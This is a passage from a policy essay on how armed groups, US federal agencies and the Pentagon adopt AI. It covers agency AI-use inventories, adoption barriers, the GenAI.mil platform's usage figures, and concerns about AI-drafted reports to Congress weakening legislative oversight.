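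Different uses of AI belong in different cells of Horowitz's table. A chatbot that drafts propaganda is cheap and requires almost no reorganization, so armed groups and ministries can both adopt it immediately. Training a leading model is expensive. Planning military operations with AI requires intelligence, secure networks and commanders who know when to trust it. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the US Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the attack on Venezuela in which US forces captured Nicolás Maduro. Those reports don't establish how much Claude contributed, but an armed group with the same model would still have lacked the aircraft, satellites and troops.

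Together, the theories suggest that armed groups will gain most where AI improves a cheap weapon they already have, and that states will gain most where AI depends on data and equipment that only they can afford. Both can happen in the same war. For example, a government may find more of an armed group's camps but also lose more helicopters.

### How quickly governments use AI

American federal agencies have adopted AI at very different speeds. According to Brookings, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. The 13 large agencies accounted for 76 percent of these uses and averaged 211 each, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and about five at small ones. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were still being tested or at an earlier stage.

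These lists are a rough guide, because agencies compile their own, some offices aren't sure what to include, and clearer instructions probably account for part of the growth. Large agencies, like large firms, also have more activities to report.

Brookings blames the delays on scarce talent, risk aversion, public distrust, and problems with procurement and funding. Fewer than 3 percent of the federal government's technical job advertisements since 2016 have mentioned AI skills. Agencies begin their budgets a year and a half before the financial year starts, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. The government also tied AI to job cuts in 2025, which may have made staff less willing to try it.

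Vaintrob (2025) argued in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the federal government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI and would probably fall further behind. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. Companies that use AI successfully gain money and experience that help them use the next version, while agencies face less pressure to keep up because they can't go out of business. As with open-weight models, the gap can widen even if the government's delay stays constant.

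The gap may be smaller when agencies are compared with ordinary businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that data on federal adoption are inconsistent, and that only 19.5 percent of American firms were using AI in May 2026 by the Census Bureau's measure. Most American firms are tiny, so the comparison makes a government department with 50,000 employees look better than it should. Still, an agency that is slow to adopt AI isn't necessarily slower than the local businesses or campaign groups that deal with it.

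Vaintrob also found that the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. An armed group or a foreign army therefore faces the part of the state that has bought the most AI, while a tenants' group in a dispute with a small housing agency may face an opponent that has barely started to use it.

Civil departments also use AI for security work. More than half of the uses listed by the Department of Justice, 170 in all, support law enforcement, as do 86 at the Department of Homeland Security. Agencies must take extra precautions with uses that have a high impact on people, but the Trump administration narrowed the definition of high impact, and nine of the Justice Department's law-enforcement uses then lost that status. A company that wants to use AI on its customers cannot relax the rules in this way, because somebody else wrote them. More than 85 percent of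 the high-impact uses already in operation across the government lacked some of the required information about how agencies were limiting the risks.

The American military has recently adopted chatbots much faster than Vaintrob's forecast would suggest. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the department had 80,000 AI users that month and that the platform had 1.5 million by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok and gave 3 million military and civilian workers access to them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Later that month an official said that more than 2 million people had used GenAI.mil in one week (Graham, 2026).

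Hierarchy seems to have helped adoption. Michael said that the rules had been unclear and that the department "just blew through that". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to start using the platform immediately, in a message quoted by Joint Base San Antonio in Texas. Soldiers have stronger reasons to obey such a message than a company's employees do. Brookings likewise found that White House directives gave cautious officials cover to experiment. A long chain of command can therefore speed up the first step of adoption, even if it distorts more complicated instructions.

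Logging in is only that first step. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, reported that more than 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil and that it had handled tens of millions of prompts in its first six months. If the total was 50 million, the average user had sent about 31 prompts, or little more than one a week. Many people joined late, so the rate was probably rising. But the total doesn't fit the claim in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) that 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil daily, because that many people sending one prompt a day would send 45 million a month.

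In April, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the staff had also built 100,000 AI agents, and the department later claimed hundreds of thousands. It says that AI has cut many tasks from months to days. But an unused agent counts as much as one that schedules repairs for a whole fleet. As of June, the department had not published error rates or any other measure of the quality of the platform's work, so the figures show wide access but not yet how much stronger the military has become.

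One early use concerns the balance of power within the state. Pentagon officials have used GenAI.mil to draft reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). Congress needs such reports to check what the military is doing, and Forethought warns that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee how governments use AI. Oversight may weaken if the Pentagon uses AI to produce ten times as many pages, rather than just to save typing, and congressional staff can't read any faster.

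A movement that benefits from a government's delay in adopting AI can't count on that delay lasting. Vaintrob warns that a government may put off adopting AI and then rush to install it after a crisis, with less time for testing and safeguards. A riot or a terrorist attack could be that crisis. The movement would then face AI that officials had barely tested and might use to decide whom to arrest.
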